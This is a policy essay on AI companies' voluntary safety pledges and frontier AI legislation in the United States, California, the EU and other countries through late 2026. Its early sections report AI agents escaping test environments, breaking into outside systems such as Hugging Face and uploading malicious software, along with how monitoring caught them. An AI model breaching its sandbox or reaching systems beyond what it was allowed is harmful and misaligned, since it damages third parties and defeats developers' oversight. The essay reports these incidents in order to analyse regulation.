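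The threat of an antitrust suit gives companies an honest reason to want legislation, but a company that would rather not slow down could also use it as an excuse for failing to coordinate. One way to tell the difference is whether the company supports a law that would remove the threat. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed pacing development through collective action by the leading companies combined with government intervention, and promised concrete proposals soon.

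### Keeping a promise and lowering the risk

A company can keep a safety commitment and still cause harm. The White House signers promised to test their models for hacking ability, and Wang and colleagues gave points for such tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such a test, which the company ran with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do. Claude models similarly reached outside companies' systems during tests with partner organisations that had not properly isolated the test environment. The tests may still have been worth running, because a company that doesn't test for a dangerous ability may unknowingly release a model that has it. But if companies are scored on whether they run tests, these tests would count as successes.

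Two escapes by OpenAI's AI agents provide weak evidence about harm itself, which compliance scores do not measure directly. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI improved its security after the July escape, but that the September escape showed the improvements were insufficient. The model got out even though its training already penalised that kind of behaviour. Detection, however, had become much faster. Researchers took about a week to discover the July break-in, while in September the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI also judged the second incident less serious. The evidence is weak because there was only one incident before the improvements and one after, and the two involved different tasks.

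Such figures would be more useful if companies published them regularly. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and at first disclosed three in which a model had reached real outside systems, or about one in 47,000. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. If every company counted incidents the same way and reported them quarterly, outsiders could see whether the rate fell after a new safeguard. They would also need to know how much damage each incident did, since a model that looks at a public website is much less dangerous than one that uploads malicious software, as Claude Mythos 5 did.

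It would still be hard to credit a pledge with any improvement, because there are so few comparable non-signers. All the leading companies also have commercial reasons to stop their models from attacking other people's computers. Wang and colleagues recommend that signers report after six months on what they have done about each commitment, partly to clarify whether they changed anything because of the pledge. Readers could learn little from these reports unless companies had recorded their practices before signing.

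The recorded rate of incidents also depends on who counts them. Two of the companies that Claude had broken into noticed nothing unusual until Anthropic told them.

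## AI pledges and federal bills in Washington, 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier AI, although senators had been proposing one since 2023 and two presidents had collected pledges from the companies that build it. The dates of the pledges and bills can rule out some explanations, since a pledge can't have stopped a bill that had already failed, but they can't prove that the pledges held back legislation.

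### The pledges of 2023 and an executive order

In May 2023, two months before the first White House pledges, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. The Biden administration presented the pledges as part of a wider government effort. That September, the White House announced that eight more companies had joined in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which also listed other federal steps on AI, such as a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and an order telling agencies to root out bias in the technology they use.

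President Biden acted before Congress did, signing Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, probably more than any company had yet used to train a model.

The order codified one of the companies' least documented promises, to share information about risks with the government.

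Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report. He could do this alone, whereas repealing a statute would have required a vote in both houses of Congress.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published an outline for a licensing law seven weeks after the first pledges. The pledges evidently did not stop senators from proposing rules much stricter than what the companies had promised. But the outline never came to a vote. Senate leaders held private forums with executives and experts that autumn, and in May 2024 they published a roadmap that was specific about research funding but vague about regulation. If something reduced the pressure on Congress to legislate in those months, the executive order is at least as likely a cause as the pledges, because legislators could cite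 it as a binding rule.

### Relief from state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its suggestions for a national AI plan. It proposed a "voluntary partnership" between the federal government and AI companies, in which companies that shared their models with federal officials would not have to follow many of the rules that states were writing. OpenAI argued that hundreds of state bills would slow American companies down while their Chinese competitors faced nothing similar.

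A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. A ceiling with a strong federal standard may protect people better than uneven state laws would, and companies would need to learn only one set of rules. But OpenAI had asked for a ceiling without a binding federal standard. Companies' own promises would then have been almost the only safety rules written specifically for frontier AI. Of all the AI pledges discussed in Washington, this one would have replaced law most directly, because the proposal itself offered promises in exchange for the ceiling.

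OpenAI's position on federal rules had also changed. Altman had asked for licensing in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a company could release a powerful model would be "disastrous". He may have sincerely changed his mind after two years in which models improved quickly without a catastrophe. But the new president opposed regulation, so OpenAI also no longer had much to fear politically from opposing licensing.

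That same month, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, without setting a federal safety standard to replace them. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband money and negotiated softer wording with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the measure on national security grounds and said it "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", according to StateScoop.

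Blackburn then rejected the compromise. She said it could let technology companies continue to exploit children and creators, and that Congress should pass federal protections before blocking state laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Supporters of federal preemption kept pushing for it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House again asked Congress to override them in its 2026 National Policy Framework. But Blackburn's condition had become hard to avoid, and by September 2026 Senate negotiators were offering to combine an override with substantial federal duties.

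### A bill that seemed close

In early September 2026, after a summer in which AI models had broken into outside companies' systems, Congress appeared ready to act. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a split over how far the bill should go, though it was still the most likely way for Congress to act that year.

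The negotiators' draft would have put AI companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

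The obstacle was partly timing, because members of Congress were about to leave Washington to campaign for the midterm elections on 3 November. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for acting before then was "essentially shut" by 16 September. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told them that an AI bill would be "impossible" before the election and probably also in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the arrival of the new Congress in January. He planned to propose a smaller bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control themselves.

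Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, planned to ask the Senate on 24 September, five days before the White House accord, to pass a bill requiring safety tests before companies release new models (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). He ended up asking on 29 September, the day of the accord.

### 29 September 2026

That morning, Semafor published Everett and Gold's (2026) *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat negotiating with him, said that their committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, and he added that this frustrated him.

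Later that day Trump had lunch at the White House with several Cabinet members, House Speaker Mike Johnson and technology executives including Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In the Senate, Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass his bill, which would have skipped the usual debate and vote. Cruz objected, and a single objection is enough to defeat such a request.

Warner's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to write enforceable technical standards. It would have required frontier developers to adopt safety plans, give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

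Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He wanted a role for "independent judges" and said federal standards had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also warned against legislating in haste, described AI as a race with China, and said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risks with Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. He did not cite the accord, whose text the White House had not yet released.

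After the lunch, Johnson told reporters that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation. He spoke about a "statement of principles" from the industry, with its internal controls and layers of review. Duball reported that Johnson also said technological change had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

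The White House then published the accord, a single page that also bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes its four layers of checks at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
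2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies already had several of these practices in place. The practices had not always worked, as OpenAI found when its models broke into Hugging Face.

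The wording is also weaker than a list of four layers suggests. The signers wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the layers, not that they would, so a company that never hires an auditor has not contradicted the statement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin notes that any government lawyer would have struck out "believe" and "should". Martin is a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies, and Martin's team had to make them effective, verifiable and enforceable. The signers used "will" only to promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

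The accord sets no penalties. Martin's larger objection is that it does not change the companies' incentives. A company will move money and computing power from capabilities to safety only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much as one spent on capabilities, or if safety failures become expensive enough. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. The accord's use of the word "should" would make it hard for the FTC to prove a broken promise anyway.

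The signers of the 2023 White House pledges expected regulations to replace the pledges. The 2026 signers wrote only that codifying their steps may make sense "over time". This wording does not commit any signer to supporting a bill, and it sets no date for judging whether the steps have worked.

### What each side thought the accord was for

Trump compared the document to "a constitution" and offered it as proof that the industry could police itself. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. All three seem to have regarded the accord as an alternative to a law.

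The companies were less definite about what would come next. Amodei called it a start, and Zuckerberg similarly told reporters that "this isn't the only thing we will ever do". Amodei had been asking for government action, but Zuckerberg could have meant more voluntary measures.

Legislators disagreed too, citing voluntary action by companies as an argument both for and against a law on the same day. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, thought that asking the industry which "self-imposed regs" it could live with might lead to a certification scheme and give state legislatures some guidance. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, cited companies' recent safety measures while speaking for Warner's bill. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who co-sponsored the bill, doubted that companies heading towards "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense.

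Outside commentators were similarly divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions open. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

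### Did the accord stop a law?

The accord probably didn't stop a federal bill in September. The negotiations had split by 11 September, and by 16 September senators had nearly given up on acting before the election. The talks were at a standstill hours before the lunch. Cruz's objections were about state laws and who should hold power over a release, and the accord changed nothing on either issue.

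Cruz has supported some binding rules on AI. In 2025 Congress passed a law he and Klobuchar had sponsored that bans publishing intimate images without consent, including fake ones made with AI. In 2026 his committee approved a bill that would make companies set chatbots to their most protective setting by default (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*). He worked on that bill with Schatz, whose frontier bill he blocked. It seems more likely that Cruz disliked Warner's bill for the reasons he gave than that he needed the accord as an excuse.

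Another explanation is the president's position. Ten days before the accord, Trump promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry, as Lau and colleagues recount. A bill he opposed would have needed two-thirds of both houses to survive a veto. The accord may therefore have resulted from the same opposition that was holding back the law. Something like this happened in 1993, when the Clinton administration turned to voluntary programmes after industry had defeated its energy tax.

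People in Washington may have expected a pledge before it existed. Amodei and Altman had publicly promised voluntary restraint on 12 September, and a senator who disliked the draft bill may have found it easier to hold out once companies were visibly doing something. Nobody has produced evidence for either possibility, and establishing one would take private papers like those Milor found for the European carmakers.

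The accord may also have lowered the chance of a law after September. The best evidence is that Johnson answered questions about legislation by praising the industry's principles. Citing a pledge as a reason not to legislate is the second warning sign from the older cases. But Johnson might have said "steady hands" even without the accord, and just had less to point to.

As with the older laws that might have failed anyway, the outcome alone can't show whether the accord stopped a law from passing. If the accord cut a law's chance of passing by January from 10 percent to 5, it did serious damage, yet in 95 out of 100 such cases the result in Congress would have been the same without it.

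### Deadlines and new bills

Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing his bill but expected Congress to be away until after the election (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Schatz wanted the Senate to return early if AI caused a catastrophe, and otherwise to take up the issue in the lame-duck session.

The administration meanwhile set up a group around the accord. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

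On 3 December the leaders of this task force and of the AI companies set deadlines for four central goals of the still nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The six companies agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

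This is an improvement on "should", because from 1 January anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have missed a date it accepted. The accord, like German industry's climate declaration, has become firmer since its signing. But there is still no penalty for missing the deadline. Auditors also report to a committee of the company's own board, so a company could hire one on time and the public could still learn nothing about the findings.

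The accord did not stop legislators from writing stricter bills. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the AI policy publication Transformer described SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, three proposals that followed the midterms. Unlike most federal proposals of the previous two years, none of them would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Federal safety rules | Effect on state AI laws |
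|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | Voluntary partnership | Relief for companies that take part |
| House budget bill, May 2025 | None | No enforcement of most of them for ten years |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Duty of care; government power to block unsafe models | Overridden |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Outside evaluation; government may block a model by going to court | Some overridden |
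| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, after the November 2026 midterms | Binding duties | Stronger state laws remain |

A law that keeps state rules in place is safer for the public if the federal part turns out to be weak, but it may also be harder to pass. Cruz had cited the patchwork of state laws as one of his reasons for blocking Warner, and the industry would no longer get its main benefit from a federal law. The sponsors have in effect given up the concession meant to win over reluctant Republicans and companies. If these bills fail, that will therefore be weak evidence about the accord.

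### Companies that ask for a law

Some companies have gone further than the accord's "over time". In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

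In a system of prior approval, such as the one for many medical devices, the company has to show that its product is safe enough before selling it. Anthropic's draft would have put the burden of proof on officials, who would have had to show that a model was dangerous, probably while knowing far less about it than the company did. The word "imminent" would have made this harder still, because a model that could help somebody build a weapon over the next two years might not qualify. On the other hand, a court could protect companies from an official who blocked a model for political reasons, and involving one would have given judges the role Cruz wanted for them.

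The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic responded that this language was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the wording. The company may have made a drafting mistake or retreated because the bill leaked. Either way, the text a company gives legislators is more informative than its public support for regulation.

In November Amodei published a more demanding outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training well before a model was ready for sale. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

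Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means that an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Critics of AI companies also use it for an earlier step, when large firms ask for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

The charge is plausible in general. In Denicolò's model, a firm can gain from a law that raises its rivals' costs more than its own. Fixed compliance costs have this effect because they take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If tests and audits cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.5% of revenue at a company that brings in $10 billion and 50% at one that brings in $100 million.

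The charge fits some provisions of Amodei's outline better than others. Evaluators and assessments carry fixed costs, so a law that applied to small developers could well protect the leaders. But Amodei aimed the outline at frontier developers, whose main competitors are other very large companies. The waiting period would most hurt the company furthest ahead in using AI to build AI, because a rival a few months behind could catch up during the wait. Anthropic is close to the front, so that provision looks more like restraint than protection, unless Anthropic expected to fall behind.

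It is also odd to reject a law as regulatory capture while accepting a pledge on the same subject. Companies that lobby for a law may influence its wording, but legislators can amend it and courts can interpret it. With the accord, as Wheeler objected, the companies themselves define how much oversight they get. A nonbinding accord therefore gives AI companies more room to write their own rules than a statute would.

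Safety advocates and Sacks made opposite complaints about Anthropic, and both could be partly right. A company might sincerely want a law and still try to shape it to suit itself. Without judging Anthropic's sincerity, legislators can keep the provisions that would bind it, such as embedded evaluators, and remove those that would mainly relieve it of obligations, such as a broad override of state laws.

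### Words and money

Lobbying records show how much AI companies care about federal policy, but not always what they want. American law requires companies to disclose how much they spend and which bills they discuss, but not which side they took. TechCrunch reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had raised its federal lobbying spending from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic from $280,000 to $720,000. OpenAI's spending grew almost sevenfold in the year after its White House pledge, when a number of AI bills were before Congress. The increase alone doesn't show whether the company supported those bills, opposed them or wanted small changes.

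Election spending is easier to interpret because the recipients state their positions. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who want one national framework for AI and opposes what it regards as a patchwork of state rules. Meta set up its own funds to back state politicians friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI safeguards and resists overriding state laws without a strong federal standard.

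Brockman signed the accord of September 2026 for OpenAI, and Zuckerberg signed it for Meta. Their spending doesn't contradict the accord, since one national framework could codify its four layers. But the money had gone towards limiting state laws that already existed or were close to passing, while a federal law that might replace them was still only something that "may make sense" later. Brockman's contribution was personal, so it is weaker evidence about OpenAI than Meta's funds are about Meta.

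Anthropic's donation is consistent with its public requests for regulation, and is stronger evidence of its position than the requests alone. The donation was modest, though, at about 0.4 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which was $4.6 billion according to figures that Martin cites from its leaked prospectus. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked eight months later, would also have overridden some of the state laws that Public First Action wanted to protect. This conflicts with the group's aims unless the draft counts as the strong federal standard it was waiting for.

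## Governments that legislated on AI and governments that relied on pledges

The companies that signed the White House and Seoul pledges sell much the same models everywhere, but governments have dealt with them differently. Congress passed no general law on AI safety, but California, New York, the European Union and South Korea did legislate. Britain, Canada and Australia each planned binding rules and then postponed them, let them lapse or dropped them.

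### California's first attempt

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, a bill that went well beyond what the companies had promised. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Before training such a model, a developer would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model killed or injured people, the first fine could have reached 10 percent of what the developer had spent on computing to train it.

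In *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter opposing the bill, OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security. It cited the White House pledges as one sign that the federal government was already acting, and wrote that the pledges had "reinforced our existing practices". That phrase fits the suspicion that companies had promised what they were already doing.

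After SB 1047 passed, fourteen business groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. In their letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), they mentioned that many of their members had supported the White House commitments. They wrote that the federal government was already "taking action" and that they could support "something similar" to the federal measures in California the following year.

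Both letters cited the pledges as a reason not to pass a binding law, which is the second of the warning signs from older industries, but neither relied on them heavily. The business groups wrote much more about liability for what other people do with a model, and Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, as Local News Matters reported. Supporters cited the same pledges in favor of the bill, arguing that companies had already agreed to most of what it required and that it would simply hold them to those commitments.

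Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, and could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also mentioned guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing, but did not cite the companies' pledges as a reason. Senator Scott Wiener's office responded that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well". Less than four months later, President Trump revoked the executive order that both letters had cited as evidence of federal action.

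### California's second attempt

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, based on their report. In July 2025 a committee strengthened the bill by adding yearly outside audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025). But by September legislators had removed the audits to satisfy opponents, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and decided that companies' assessments of the models they use internally would stay confidential. They also narrowed the list of incidents that a company must report.

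That last change turned out to matter. The July draft covered any loss of control over a model that caused injury or damaged someone's property. In the final law, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the harm is on the scale of a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody is known to have been hurt. The company probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in, though it might have had one under the earlier draft. (A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but generally not during a test designed to provoke that behaviour.)

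OpenAI had asked for more far-reaching changes. In August 2025, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Both the European code of practice and a safety agreement with a federal agency would have qualified. Lehane argued that federal testers had access to secret information and expertise that a state lacks. That is a fair point about testing, but under this proposal a company that signed an agreement would have satisfied state law whether or not it kept the agreement.

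The California Legislature accepted a much smaller version of the idea. *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lets a company follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's own, provided a state agency has first found the federal standard at least roughly as strict. A company that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates California law.

Anthropic supported SB 53. It wrote to legislators that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and warned that without it companies might cut back on safety to compete. Trade groups still wanted changes, such as 60 days to correct a violation before any fine. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

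By August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against California's SB 53, wanted the state to strengthen it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other people's systems. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research: "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails."

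OpenAI had just started paying for such monitoring itself, so a law would have imposed the same cost on its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, suggested in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the rules might protect established companies from newcomers but might also be necessary. The worry about newcomers is smaller if the new duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as most of SB 53 does. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when there was little time to pass anything.

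In September 2026 California returned to the audits it had dropped a year earlier, but did not make them compulsory. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework". Twenty days after Newsom signed, six companies said at the White House that each company should have an outside auditor. If the two efforts are combined, California will have helped to define what a qualified auditor is, but the promise to hire one will still depend on the accord.

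### New York, Brussels and Seoul

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The signed law kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days, and is due to take effect in January 2027.

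The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT and the main AI pledges, but a voluntary arrangement nearly replaced one part of it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that the makers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules. Since August 2025 the makers of the largest models have been legally required to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them if they don't.

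The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet that duty. Signing is voluntary, but Meta, which refused to sign, still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. That requirement removes most of the benefit of staying out, much as the US children's privacy law does.

South Korea co-hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and its parliament passed a general AI law that December. The commitments didn't stop the law, though legislators had been discussing AI bills for years and might have acted at the same time without the commitments. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce risks. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is very little for a large AI company, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first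 year.

### London, Ottawa and Canberra

Britain is the clearest case of a government treating pledges as a reason to wait. In February 2024 the Conservative government said it would consider legislating only if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks and it was not confident that companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. That autumn its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would turn the companies' voluntary agreements into law. The government then postponed the bill, reportedly in part to align with the Trump administration, and had not introduced one by early December 2026.

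Canada already had an AI bill before its parliament when it published a voluntary code for generative AI in September 2023. The government presented the code as a stopgap until the bill became law. The bill had drawn heavy criticism, partly because it left so much for ministers to decide later, and it lapsed when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended parliament during a political crisis in January 2025. The code outlasted the bill, but there is no sign that it caused the bill to fail.

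Australia published a voluntary standard and a proposal for mandatory rules on the same day in September 2024. Each contained ten "guardrails", nine of which were nearly identical in the two documents, so a company could prepare for the law by following the standard. In December 2025 the government dropped the mandatory version and said it would rely mainly on existing laws. The voluntary standard, in effect a first draft of the law, has therefore replaced it, at least for now. But the Australian rules were mostly about organisations that use AI in risky settings, so they are only loosely comparable to a law on frontier developers.

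| Place | Voluntary measure | Binding law | Did anyone cite the voluntary measure as a reason not to legislate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | White House pledges | SB 1047 vetoed; SB 53 in force since January 2026 | Yes, OpenAI and business groups, against SB 1047 |
| New York | The same pledges | RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | No clear example |
| European Union | Codes of conduct that three governments proposed | AI Act, with fines for the largest models since August 2026 | Yes, France, Germany and Italy, without success |
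| South Korea | Seoul commitments | In force since January 2026, with very small fines | No clear example |
| Britain | Seoul commitments and earlier agreements | Bill postponed | Yes, the government of early 2024 |
| Canada | Code of 2023 | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | No, the government called the code a stopgap |
| Australia | Standard of 2024 | Mandatory version dropped in December 2025 | Officials mainly cited existing laws |

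### Pledges as drafts of laws

The best argument that pledges don't head off laws is that many laws grow out of them. Wildeford compares AI with aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations and governments later based regulations on those practices. On this account, a company first writes its own policy, as Anthropic did with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments then persuade more companies to promise something similar. Once the practice has proved workable, legislators can require it of everyone and add to it. A government that tried to write detailed rules first would be guessing at what works, and a bad rule can last for decades.

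SB 53 fits this account closely. California's legislators wrote into the law that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". The duties to describe how a company protects unreleased model weights and to publish a report with each new model each correspond to a White House pledge. The European code also calls for a framework with defined levels of risk and safeguards for each level, much like those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published before drafting began.

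SB 53 also went further than the pledges in some ways. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, while few signers of the White House pledge had shown that they shared information about risks with the government. It also protects employees who report dangers, which none of the main pledges did.

Wildeford doubts that AI can follow aviation's path all the way. Aviation had decades to turn habits into rules, whereas AI models can go from guessing at random to outperforming people on a task in two or three years. Companies also abandon promises, as Google did in early 2025 when it withdrew its 2018 commitment not to develop AI for weapons. Regulators usually learn from accidents, as Pennsylvania did when it passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911, but some AI accidents might be too large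 to learn from.

Aviation's history also supports pledges less than the comparison suggests. The United States began licensing pilots and aircraft under a 1926 law, only twelve years after the first scheduled airline flight. Much of the industry's later voluntary safety work therefore took place under a regulator that could ground aircraft.

### One duty in three forms

Critics of this view can reply that a law copied from a pledge may lock in the level of safety the industry prefers, because legislators make what companies already do the legal standard and then move on to other subjects. The changes between SB 1047 and SB 53 give this reply some support. SB 53 kept the duty to publish a framework, which the leading companies had already accepted, but dropped compulsory audits, the shutdown capability and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, all of which would have cost them more.

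Comparing one duty across its voluntary and legal forms is a better test than counting clauses. Here is the duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework:

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Companies that signed | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Code signers with models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; others must comply another way |
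| Who can read it | The public, with exceptions for sensitive details | The public, with redactions that the company must justify | Mainly the regulator |
| Who sets the limits on risk | The company | The company | The company, following the code's requirements |
| Must it stop if risk is too high? | Yes, by its own promise | Only if its framework says so | Yes, if it signed the code |
| Changing the framework | No set procedure | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Send the new version to the regulator |
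| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

One important advantage of the legal forms over the pledge is that they can be enforced. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a company that ignores its own framework. A company also violates the law if it makes a misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

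In another way, SB 53 is weaker than the Seoul pledge to hold back models that are too risky. It makes a company describe how it sets thresholds and considers them when deciding on a release, but doesn't require it to hold any models back. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause. If the change was material, the law required Anthropic to publish it with a justification. Nobody could have demanded that the year before, but the law didn't require Anthropic to keep the commitments.

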